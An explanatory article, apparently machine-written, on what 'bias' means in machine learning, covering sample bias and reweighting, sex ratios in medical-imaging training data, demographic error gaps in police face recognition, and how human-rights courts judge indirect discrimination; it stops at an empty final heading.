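# Sample bias and discrimination in machine learning, and whether learned models must be biased

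## Learned models, samples and the several meanings of bias

Machine learning produces rules for prediction or decision by fitting them to examples, instead of having a programmer write them by hand. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, list lending, hiring, online advertising, pretrial detention and welfare eligibility among its uses. People often complain that such systems are "biased", and a common answer is that all of them are and must be. The complaint and the answer may use the word in different senses. "Bias" can refer to the statistical problem of examples that misrepresent the people to whom the rule will apply. It can also mean that the rule treats groups of people in ways that breach their right to equality, which is a legal and moral matter. The word has other technical meanings too, some of which are harmless.

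### Fitting a model to examples

A learned model is a rule whose settings come from examples. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. In *Linear Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, the example is the price of a house:

price = w₁ × area + w₂ × age + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each square metre and each year adds to or subtracts from the predicted price, and b is a constant added to every prediction. The developer doesn't know the right values in advance, so they collect a training sample, here a record of past sales with their prices, and choose a loss function, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded prices. The usual choice is to square each error and take the average. Fitting the model means searching for the values that make this average as small as possible. A large neural network may have billions of such values,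 and because no single formula gives them, its developers find them through many small corrections, but the aim is still to reduce a loss on a training sample.

Three data points from the same chapter are enough to show the whole procedure. Suppose a benefits office wants to predict which claimants it has overpaid, and looks only at how many of their last two income reports they filed on time. It has three old files. The office overpaid the claimant who filed no report and the claimant who filed one, and paid the claimant who filed both correctly. Writing 1 for an overpayment and 0 for a correct payment, the straight line with the smallest squared error is

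score = 7/6 − 1/2 × (reports filed)

which gives the three claimants scores of about 1.17, 0.67 and 0.17. The office then picks a threshold, say 0.5, and investigates every new claimant who scores above it. In practice that means everyone who missed a report.

The office wants the model for those new claimants, since it already knows the answer for the few people in its training sample. The population is all the people or cases to which the office will apply the model. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning, stress that learning means generalizing to unseen cases, and that it works only when the examples are numerous and varied enough and record the outcome reliably. Three files are plainly too few, but even three hundred thousand might be inadequate if they came from the wrong people or recorded the wrong thing.

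### The benefits office

The figures in this example are invented, but the number of claimants is realistic. The office has 10,000 claimants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B, and the two groups differ in ethnic origin. It has overpaid 10% of group A (800 people) and 20% of group B (400 people), but does not know who they are. It fits a model to old files that its investigators have checked, scores all 10,000 claimants, and investigates those with high scores.

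A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome. Here the base rates are 10% for group A, 20% for group B and 12% for everyone together. These are the true rates among the claimants, and the rates in the old files may differ.

A false positive is a claimant whom the office paid correctly but the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, so its denominator is the number of correctly paid claimants, which is 7,200 in group A and 1,600 in group B. Suppose the model wrongly flags 720 people in group A and 320 in group B. Group A has more than twice as many false positives, but its rate is 10% and group B's is 20%. A correctly paid claimant in group B is therefore twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group A.

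That gap is a disparity, meaning any measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors, whether or not it is wrong. It attracts attention because A and B are protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery. In many US cities, white people were more than twice as likely as Black people to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. They remark that there would have been no comparable outcry if Amazon had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. For them, whether a disparity is discrimination depends on whether it is harmful and whether it is justified, and neither can be judged from the numbers alone.

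### What people mean by "bias"

According to Oswald and Paul in *Bias*, the word "bias" probably comes from the Old French *biais*, a slant, and criminologists, computer scientists and lawyers now define it differently. Seven senses of the word are relevant here.

| Sense | Meaning | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Sample bias | A systematic difference between the training sample and the population, caused by how someone selected the cases | Investigators checked files from one city, and the model scores claimants everywhere |
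| Label bias | A systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome one meant to predict | Officers wrote "overpaid" whenever a claimant left a letter unanswered |
| Estimator bias | The difference between the average of an estimate over repeated samples and the true value | A method puts the overall overpayment rate at 9% on average, when the truth is 12% |
| Inductive bias | Whatever makes a learning method prefer one generalization over others that fit the training sample equally well | Two curves fit the old files equally well, and the method picks the smoother |
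| Bias term | A constant that a model adds to its weighted sum | The 7/6 in the formula above |
| Societal bias | Injustice in the world that correct data record faithfully | Employers shut group B out of steady jobs, irregular wages lead to overpayments, and the files show this accurately |
| Discrimination | Treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, or applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification | The office adds points to the score of everyone in group B |

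Sampling error is missing from the table because it arises by chance. If the office draws 100 files by lottery, it may find 15 overpayments even though the rate in the population is 12%. A larger draw reduces this kind of error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes random error, which balances out on average, from bias, which systematically distorts the result. If the files all come from one city, checking ten times as many does not correct the bias from leaving out claimants who live elsewhere.

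Of the meanings of "bias", the bias term has the least to do with anyone's rights. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, trace the name to ADALINE, an early neural network that the engineer Bernard Widrow developed in 1960. Removing this constant can make a model's results much worse. In the three-file example, a line without a constant has to pass through zero, and the best such line is score = 1/5 × (reports filed). This reverses the ranking, giving the highest score to the one claimant whom the office paid correctly.

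Estimator bias can be a fault, but it can also be a deliberate choice. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give an example of the fault, a delivery company whose predicted arrival times are consistently a few hours too early. Danks and London (2017) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that a biased estimator may vary much less from one small sample to the next than an unbiased one, so a developer who wants reliable predictions has good reason to prefer it.

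Danks and London define bias in general as deviation from a standard, and argue that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. A self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh may be perfectly suited to Pittsburgh's traffic but poorly suited to traffic in the United States as a whole. Anyone who alleges bias therefore has to name the standard. This applies to most of the meanings in the table, but not to the bias term, which isn't a deviation from any standard.

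### How the fairness sense entered computing

Researchers usually trace the moral sense of "bias" in computing to "Bias in Computer Systems", a 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. The same definition appeared slightly earlier in *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, a workshop report by Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996). On this definition, a computer system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. The discrimination must be both systematic and unfair, so the definition excludes systematic errors that lead to no unfair outcome and unfair outcomes that happen once by accident.

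Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted such biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes that existed before the system. Technical bias comes from design decisions and the limits of the equipment. One example in the workshop report is a voting machine that displayed its text well above the eye level of shorter voters. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, as when schools give software that rewards competition to pupils whose culture values cooperation.

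Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, accepts the basic contrast between value-neutral bias and "bias of moral import" but finds the three categories too coarse. Her test case is Street Bump, a smartphone app that reported potholes to the city of Boston. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they reported more potholes. The case fits all three categories because the inequality existed before the app, the app depended on particular technology, and its designers had misjudged who would use it. Stinson proposes asking separately where in the system a bias is located and who is responsible for it. Because a single fault can have several origins, her objection weakens the classification but not the definition of bias.

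Machine learning researchers later applied the word to data, and it became ambiguous again. Mitchell and colleagues, whose catalogue first appeared in 2018, distinguished two reasons their field called data "biased". Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. It covers unrepresentative sampling and systematic measurement errors, and so includes both sample bias and label bias. Societal bias concerns objectionable social structures, which even perfectly accurate data may reflect. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, describe it as a second gap, between the observable world and the world that would exist if society had eliminated illegitimate discrimination.

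Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical from normative bias by asking what would follow if someone could measure crime perfectly. The data would then have no statistical bias, but they would still be biased in the normative sense, because crime rates reflect an unjust society, including its decisions about what counts as a crime. In real data the two kinds of bias often occur together. Where police arrest members of one race more readily, for example, arrest records overstate that group's share of crime, so a social injustice produces a measurement error.

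Researchers disagree about what "bias" means. Mitchell and colleagues use "statistical bias" for a faulty sample or a faulty measurement, though they concede in a footnote that statisticians speak of biased estimators and never of biased data. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use the term for estimator bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum made unfairness part of the meaning of "bias". Ekstrand and colleagues instead use "bias" for a fact about a system and "fairness" for the judgement on it, which lets them say that a developer may introduce one bias on purpose to correct another. Lindloff and Siegert go further and hold that the proper opposite of fairness is discrimination rather than bias.

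### "Every model is biased"

The sentence "every model is biased" means different things depending on the sense of "bias". If it refers to the bias term, it is roughly true of neural networks and has no moral significance. If it refers to inductive bias, it is a thesis about the logic of learning, and Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, support it by citing a 1980 report by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. If the thesis is right, it applies equally to models that wrong nobody.

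The claim that learned models must be biased is false for estimator bias, since the average of a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the population's average. For sample bias, it depends on how people chose the cases. Files that the office draws by lottery from all 10,000 claimants have sampling error but no sample bias. For societal bias, it depends on the subject. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan examined the 30 competitions with the largest prizes on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. They found 14 that called for decisions about individuals and 5 more whose results would directly affect people. They saw no obvious direct effect on anyone in 9 others, including one on ocean health, and could not classify the remaining 2. Discrimination also depends on use. In an example from Stinson, alphabetical order is a fair way to form queues at a conference desk but an unfair way to hand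 out something scarce.

Several well-known statements of the claim that learned models must be biased are weaker than they sound. Schwartz and colleagues write that nobody can achieve "zero risk of bias" in an AI system, and Friedman and colleagues called freedom from bias an ideal that may be impossible to assure. Both remarks concern what a developer can guarantee, and a system may well be free of a fault even though nobody can prove it. Emory and Grossman do say that building a model without some statistical bias is nearly impossible, but they count unrepresentative data, labelling mistakes, poor fit and changes in the world after training as statistical bias. Each addition to such a list makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about any particular model.

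Two questions remain. The first is how the statistical senses of bias relate to the human-rights sense. Emory and Grossman hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, but the case of perfectly measured crime suggests that a model could treat people wrongly even if its data contain no statistical fault. The second is in which senses bias is unavoidable. Each sense needs a separate answer, because a proof that learning requires assumptions would not show that the benefits office must wrongly investigate group B at twice the rate of group A.

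## Sample bias: how a training sample misrepresents a population

A training sample usually leaves out most of the people the model will be applied to. This does no harm if the people in the sample resemble those outside it, which depends on how the sample was chosen. Each member of the population has a selection probability, the chance of ending up in the sample. If the benefits office draws 100 of its 10,000 claimants by lottery, every claimant's selection probability is 1%. If investigators take files from only one city, the probability is zero for everyone who lives elsewhere.

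Unequal selection probabilities don't always distort an average. They distort it when the people with a high chance of selection also have the outcome more often, or less often, than others. Apart from chance,

sample average − population average = covariance of selection probability and outcome ÷ average selection probability

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero when they are unrelated. Suppose the office investigates random samples of 10% of group A and 40% of group B, which gives 800 files from each group. Investigators find 80 overpayments in group A's files and 160 in group B's. Together, 240 of the 1,600 files show an overpayment, a rate of 15%, although the true rate among all claimants is 12%. Dividing the covariance, 0.0048, by the average selection probability, 0.16, gives the extra 3 percentage points.

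In a small sample, sampling error can be as large as sample bias, but it shrinks as the sample grows. With a lottery of 100 files, the estimated overpayment rate is typically off by about √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or 3.2 percentage points. With 400 files, it is typically off by 1.6 points. Doubling the unequal investigation, to 20% of group A and 80% of group B, would not reduce the bias, because investigators would find 480 overpayments in 3,200 files, which is still 15% rather than the true 12%. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) gives the classic example of the American magazine *Literary Digest*'s poll before the 1936 presidential election. The poll over-represented rich people and predicted the wrong winner, despite more than two million replies.

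### How people go missing

Some people are missing from the source of the data, which statisticians call a coverage gap. The Boston pothole app had this problem because it could not collect data from residents without a smartphone. Other people can be reached but don't respond. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that protected groups are more reluctant to give information that someone could use against them.

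Developers can worsen the effects of non-response by deleting incomplete records. The Adult dataset, a standard test case in fairness research, holds 48,842 census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. About 6% of the records lack an occupation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested whether the gaps in the data were completely random and confidently rejected that hypothesis. Yet the common software packages for measuring fairness either delete incomplete records or require the user to have removed them already. In the three datasets the researchers studied, the favourable outcome was usually more evenly spread between groups in the incomplete records than in the rest, so deleting them tended to leave a less fair sample.

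Selective recording is harder to notice, because the people are in the records and only some of their outcomes are missing. A court can learn whether a released defendant was arrested again, but not whether a detained defendant would have been if released. A lender sees repayments only from the applicants it approved. Mitchell and colleagues call both cases "selective labels".

Police checks also produce selective records. Officers in South Wales chose 257 adults and 14 children for face scans in 2025, and 24% of them belonged to ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the area's population and 11% of the people arrested there. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) takes these figures from a Guardian report, according to which ethnic minority people were four times as likely as white people to be scanned. The benefits office has the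 same four-to-one ratio between its groups. The scan figures alone don't show whether the officers had good reasons for their choices, but anyone who used the records as a sample of the public would have to correct for the ratio.

### Reweighting the benefits office's files

Suppose the office doesn't correct for it. It takes the records of all 10,000 claimants and codes everyone it never investigated as correctly paid. Group A then has 80 recorded overpayments among 8,000 people, a rate of 1%, and group B has 160 among 2,000, a rate of 8%. Group B appears eight times as likely to have an overpayment, but it is actually twice as likely. Each recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the probability of being investigated (10% × 0.1 for group A and 20% × 0.4 for group B), so the fourfold difference in investigation multiplies the twofold difference in overpayment.

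Strictly, this is label bias caused by selection. The records include everyone, but 8,400 of them have labels that nobody checked, and 960 of those labels are wrong.

The office can repair the damage because it knows how it chose the files. It sets aside the unchecked records and divides each count by the selection probability:

group A: 80 ÷ 0.1 = 800

group B: 160 ÷ 0.4 = 400

These are the true totals. In effect, each checked file from group A represents 10 claimants and each checked file from group B represents 2.5. To fit a model, the developer multiplies each file's contribution to the loss by that file's weight, so that the 1,600 files stand in for the whole population of 10,000. Weighting removes the sample bias but not the sampling error. A different random draw from group A could easily have given an estimate of 720 or 880.

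### When reweighting fails

The calculation needs the real selection probabilities, and an office that relies on its investigators' hunches doesn't have them. Suppose the investigators still check 800 of group A's files but choose the ones that look suspicious, and find 160 overpayments. Dividing by 10% now gives 1,600, twice the true number, because 10% was only the average chance of selection. Overpaid claimants had a 20% chance of being selected, and the others had about a 9% chance.

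If the hunches depended only on something in the files, such as missed income reports, the office could still estimate the probability of overpayment for each number of missed reports. Statisticians then call the unchecked outcomes "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing depends only on recorded facts. If the investigators instead went by a claimant's manner on the telephone, which nobody wrote down, and that manner was a sign of overpayment, the outcomes are "missing not at random" and the office can't calculate these probabilities from its files. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that no test on the data can distinguish these two situations, because it would require the missing values. The office would have to investigate some claimants at random to find out.

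Reweighting also fails for people who had no chance of being selected, because it divides by the probability of selection, which for them is zero. If courts have never released a certain kind of defendant, there is no record of what such defendants do after release. Mitchell and colleagues describe two ways around this. A developer can extrapolate from the defendants whom courts did release, which may work poorly for defendants unlike them, or assume that every defendant of the kind courts always detained would have committed a crime. They think such assumptions are unlikely to hold.

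Lastly, the weights restore the population the files came from, which may have changed. If a simpler form has since halved group A's overpayments to 400, the old files will still give 800. Holding back some of the files as a test won't reveal the error, because the test files are equally out of date. *Machine learning for medical imaging* makes this criticism of a common practice in its field, testing a model on a random part of the pool that supplied the training data. The paper recommends test data that match the patients on whom doctors will use the model.

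### What "representative" means

People often call a sample representative when each group makes up the same share of the sample as of the population. The lottery of 100 claimants meets this standard on average, with about 80 files from group A and 20 from group B. But only about four of group B's files will show an overpayment, and the estimated overpayment rate will typically be off by 9 percentage points for group B, compared with 3.4 for group A.

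If the office instead draws 50 files from each group, the typical errors become 5.7 points for group B and 4.2 for group A. This sample no longer matches the population's proportions, and its unweighted average would overstate the overall rate of overpayment. But the office knows the selection probabilities, so it can weight the files to estimate the overall rate. "Representative" can mean that a sample has the right proportions or that it has enough cases from every group for the office to draw conclusions about each. A small sample often can't meet both conditions, and which matters more depends on the use.

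Under either meaning, someone must also decide which groups count. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines a model that diagnoses an enlarged heart, comparing its results for patients grouped by recorded characteristics such as race with its results for subgroups that an algorithm discovered. The model's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it detected, ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the discovered subgroups. Among the recorded groups, sensitivity differed most from the average for Black patients, for whom it was 0.13 higher. A sample with the correct proportions by race and sex could still cover the discovered subgroups poorly.

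### Changing the mix in medical imaging

Intuitively, a model should work better for a group as that group's share of the training sample grows. Researchers can test this directly with medical images by keeping the sample the same size and changing only its composition.

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, did this with chest X-rays. They mainly used a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 112,120 images of 30,805 patients and labels for 14 diseases. They trained neural networks on samples in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images, and kept the number of cases of each disease equal between the sexes. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and tested each model on men and women separately. They measured performance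 by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than one without it.

Models trained on images of only one sex did worse on the other. When one sex made up 25% of the training sample, models still performed significantly worse on that sex, on average across the diseases, than models trained on a balanced sample. Models trained on a balanced sample did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex. The same tendency appeared with two other network designs and in a second X-ray collection, CheXpert.

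Brain scans gave a different result. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease at the same five sex ratios, with 379 scans in each combined training and validation set. One model converted a weighted sum of the patient's age and three brain volumes into a probability. The sex ratio had no significant effect on this model. The other was a neural network that used the whole scan. On the harder task of predicting which patients with mild impairment would develop Alzheimer's, its accuracy improved for both sexes as the share of women rose. The researchers suggest that women may be diagnosed at an earlier stage of the disease, which would make their scans more informative for training. They note that both models relied on standard brain maps made from other people's scans, so even the "all-male"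 samples contained some information about women. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of the sex ratio.

Petersen also worked on a re-examination of the X-ray result, *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023). The team noticed that some patients in the NIH collection had a single image and one had 184, so a few people dominated the training data. They kept one image per patient, preferring images with a disease label, and trained models with 0%, 50% and 100% women. The share of women still affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain all the gaps between the sexes. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, models trained and tested on NIH images did better on men even when every training image showed a woman, while on CheXpert the gap was reversed.

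A biological cause should have produced the same gap in both collections. The researchers also tested whether the gap arose because breast tissue obscures the lungs. They cropped the lower two fifths from every image, and the gap remained. They then trained models on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps for pneumothorax appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection was used for training, so at least part of the cause must lie in the test images or their labels. A follow-up, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), investigated chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Among NIH patients with the condition, drains were more common in the men's images than in the women's. A model that has learned to detect drains would therefore find more of the men's cases, and changing the share of women in the training sample would not remove that advantage.

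Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. They took models already trained on a random part of a dataset and trained them further on 11 samples of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The share of older patients did not affect a chest X-ray model's accuracy on those patients. A skin-lesion detection model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its further training had included none from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the earlier training nor the model's poor initial performance on it reliably predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share.

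A better guide was the distance between the groups in the model's internal representation, the set of numbers into which it converts each image. If young and old patients with the same diagnosis produce similar numbers, examples from one group also help the model learn about the other, but if the numbers differ, the model needs examples from both. Alloula and colleagues prove this only for models in which just the final layer changes during further training. The models tested on "0%" samples had usually been trained on the absent group earlier, so the experiments don't show that developers can safely leave a group out from the start.

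A gap in accuracy between groups does not prove sample bias. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains that even the best possible predictors for each group can differ in accuracy if the groups have different distributions of risk.

### Error gaps in face recognition

The best-known errors blamed on an unbalanced training sample come from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru measured these errors without access to the companies' training samples.

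Matching faces to identities is a different task, in which a false positive links two different people. The US standards agency NIST tested it with 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from government databases. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. One result suggests that the training sample plays a part. Many algorithms produced high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but NIST (2019) found low rates in a number of algorithms developed in China, whose makers probably had more East Asian faces to train on. This evidence is indirect because NIST did not vary the training samples.

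The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist. It pointed out that five of the 17 most accurate algorithms missed fewer than 1% of true matches in every group. That answers complaints about missed matches well, but the largest gaps NIST had found were in false positives. False positives can lead to wrongful arrests, and FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026.

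NIST still runs its test, and last updated *FRTE Demographics* in March 2025. For the false positive table, it compares good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with each algorithm set to an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. NIST attributes false positives mainly to similar anatomy, and lists under-representation in the training images as one possible cause of the differences between groups. Accuracy has improved broadly since 2017, and NIST now names the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

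The British police's national database, for example, used version 5.5 of a facial recognition program by the company Cognitec. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that version 5.9 was available and that, according to Cognitec, later versions had much less bias. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers searched for photographs of 401 volunteers among about 180,000 police images, with equal numbers from each of six combinations of ethnicity and sex. The program reports a match when its similarity score for two faces exceeds a threshold, and the errors depended heavily on that threshold.

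| Volunteers | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | True matches found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |

At 0.9 the program made no false matches in any group, but it missed more true ones. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had pressed to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

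A false match harms the person in the database who wrongly becomes a candidate. That person is usually from the same group as the person in the search photograph, so who becomes a candidate also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory used reweighting to separate this effect from the algorithm's own bias. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4%. When the testers weighted the searches to match police arrests, the shares became 9% and 29%. They concluded that the mix of searches can matter more than the algorithm's own bias. But Black women accounted for only about 1% of those arrests, and white men for 69%, so even after reweighting, Black women's share of false candidates was about nine times their share of arrests.

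The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports results for the Home Office's chosen replacement program on the same volunteers and photographs. Across a range of thresholds, the program found every true match and made no false matches in any group, but gaps between groups reappeared outside that range. The older program's unequal errors were therefore not an unavoidable result of the faces themselves, though the comparison can't show whether the improvement came from a better training sample or a better design. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly of good quality. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the police inspectorate found that officers had been uploading blurred pictures, and that the algorithm in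 use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

Tests of live facial recognition cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist, can produce too few false alerts to establish or rule out a gap between groups. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the difference in false alerts between groups was statistically significant at a threshold of 50 but not at 55, a setting that some police deployments have used. At 55, with a watchlist of 180,000 faces, only three volunteers set off a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man.

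## Discrimination as a breach of human rights

Tests found that the British police's facial recognition program wrongly matched Black women far more often than white people. To call this disparity discrimination, a lawyer has to show that it follows a protected characteristic, puts people at a disadvantage in something the law protects, and has no adequate justification. The main human-rights treaties are older than machine learning, and their conditions for discrimination are the same whether a statistical model or an official's rule of thumb produces the disparity.

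### What the treaties prohibit

Article 26 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a 1966 United Nations treaty, contains the broadest prohibition. It makes everyone equal before the law and requires the law to protect people against discrimination on any ground, such as race, sex, religion, national origin "or other status". Article 2 is narrower because it covers only the Covenant's own rights, such as privacy and a fair trial. States must secure these rights for everyone under their authority without distinction, and must develop and enforce judicial remedies for breaches.

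The Covenant doesn't define discrimination, but the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, defined it in *General comment No. 18* (1989). Discrimination is any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference that is based on a ground such as race or sex and has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. A distinction is not discrimination if its criteria are reasonable and objective and its aim is legitimate under the Covenant. The Committee also reads Article 26 as covering every field that public authorities regulate. For example, the Covenant doesn't grant a right to unemployment benefit, but in 1987 the Committee found the Netherlands in breach of Article 26 because married women, unlike married men, had to prove that they were breadwinners to receive it.

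Article 1 of the United Nations' 1965 convention on racial discrimination covers distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin in any field of public life. It excludes distinctions that a state makes between citizens and non-citizens, and in 2021 the International Court of Justice held that "national origin" does not include a person's current nationality. Someone who complains under the convention about a model that uses nationality may therefore have to show that the model affects people of a particular ethnic origin.

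In Europe the central provision is Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) explains it case by case. Article 14 forbids discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. A complaint must therefore concern a subject that one of those rights covers, though the state need not have breached that right. The Court has applied the article to employment, education and social security. The later Protocol No. 12 extends the prohibition to any right set out in law, but only for states that have ratified it, which include the Netherlands but not the United Kingdom.

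Phrases such as "reasonable and objective" can be interpreted in many ways. *Implicit taxonomy of the equality jurisprudence of the UN Human Rights Committee* analyses the Committee's decisions and concludes that its stated doctrine gives little guidance in actual cases. The best predictor of a violation is whether the state relied on a "suspect" criterion, one the Committee treats with particular suspicion. The Committee has seldom cleared a state that used such a criterion, and has seldom found a violation otherwise.

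### The test for discrimination

If the benefits office adds points to the score of everyone in group B, it discriminates directly. If it scores people on missed income reports, and group B's members miss more of them, it may discriminate indirectly. A practice can discriminate even if it isn't a written rule. In Malta, men and women were equally eligible for jury service, but hardly any women served because of how officials compiled the lists and granted exemptions. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2006 that this practice was discriminatory.

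The Court first asks whether the people it is comparing are in relevantly similar situations, which depends on the complaint. Prisoners awaiting trial are comparable to convicted prisoners for complaints about conjugal visits, but the Court held that they are not for complaints about whether social security payments should continue. In the benefits office, correctly paid claimants in group A and group B seem comparable, because they receive the same benefit under the same conditions and owe the office nothing.

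The next consideration is the difference in treatment, which here is group B's doubled false positive rate. How serious that difference is depends on what an investigation involves, which may be a short telephone call or the suspension of a family's income.

The office must then name a legitimate aim, such as recovering public money, and show that the difference in treatment serves it. A difference in treatment can fail this test even when its aim is respectable. Turkey argued that its law making married women take their husband's surname preserved family unity, but the Court saw no connection between the two.

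Finally, the means must be proportionate to the aim. The Court looks for a fair balance between the interests of the community and the rights of the individual, and it usually gives governments wide discretion over social and economic policy. A measure can pass this test even if it burdens one group more than others. In 2014 the Court acknowledged that France's ban on covering the face in public particularly affected Muslim women who wished to wear the full-face veil, but it held that the ban was justified. In many legal systems, courts also consider at this stage whether a less discriminatory method would have worked.

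Governments have much less discretion over race. Under the Court's case law, nobody can justify a difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin. The extra points for group B would therefore be unlawful however much money they recovered, but a court would still have to weigh the missed reports.

Identical treatment can also be discriminatory. Greece barred everyone with a serious criminal conviction from becoming a chartered accountant, including a man whose offence was refusing, for religious reasons, to wear a military uniform. The Court ruled in 2000 that Greece should have treated his case differently. Both the Court and the Human Rights Committee accept that a state may, and sometimes must, treat groups differently to correct existing inequalities.

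### Statistics as evidence, and why intent is unnecessary

The leading European case on indirect discrimination, *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), concerned a test of children's ability. Psychologists in Ostrava tested children and recommended some of them for "special schools", which taught a simpler curriculum intended for children with mental disabilities. Eighteen Roma children who had gone to these schools between 1996 and 1999 complained to the European Court of Human Rights of discrimination in their right to education. They did not allege that anyone had meant to harm them. A first panel of judges rejected their complaint by six votes to one, but the court's Grand Chamber upheld it by thirteen votes to four.

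Their main evidence was a survey of the head teachers of the city's 8 special schools and 69 primary schools:

| | Roma | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| In special schools | 762 | 598 |
| In primary schools | about 754 | about 32,618 |
| Share in special schools | 50.3% | 1.8% |

A Roma child was therefore almost 28 times as likely as another child to attend a special school (27 times, according to the judgment). The government objected that the figures reflected the head teachers' opinions and that no official record of pupils' ethnic origin existed. The judges accepted that the survey might not be entirely reliable, but the government had provided no alternative figures, and reports by independent bodies and by the Czech authorities themselves supported the same conclusion.

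In 2001 the Court had said that statistics could not by themselves reveal a discriminatory practice. In *D.H.* it held that statistics which prove "reliable and significant" on critical examination are enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination. The burden of proof then moves to the state, which must show that the difference has objective causes unrelated to ethnic origin. The judges reasoned that applicants would find indirect discrimination extremely difficult to prove without that shift. They also held that applicants need not prove discriminatory intent.

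The Czech government argued that all the children had taken the same tests and that their parents had consented. The judges answered that the tests' designers had the majority population in mind, and that the Czech authorities had admitted in 1999 that Roma children of average or above-average intellect often ended up in special schools. They held that the danger of bias was enough to disqualify the tests as a justification, without ruling on whether the tests were scientifically valid. The parents had signed a pre-completed form that didn't mention the alternatives, and in any case the Court does not allow people to waive their right not to suffer racial discrimination.

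Because the practice had harmed Roma children as a group, the Court did not examine whether each of the eighteen had been wrongly placed. It awarded each of them €4,000. Judge Zupančič dissented, calling the result close to absurd because he believed the Czech Republic was the only state in the Convention system that had tackled the educational difficulties of Roma children.

A developer who says that a model receives no information about race, and that nobody meant to disadvantage anyone, is offering the same kind of defence as the Czech government. This defence answers an accusation of deliberate discrimination, but the state still has to justify the model once reliable figures show that a protected group fares much worse.

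### Why accuracy is not a defence by itself

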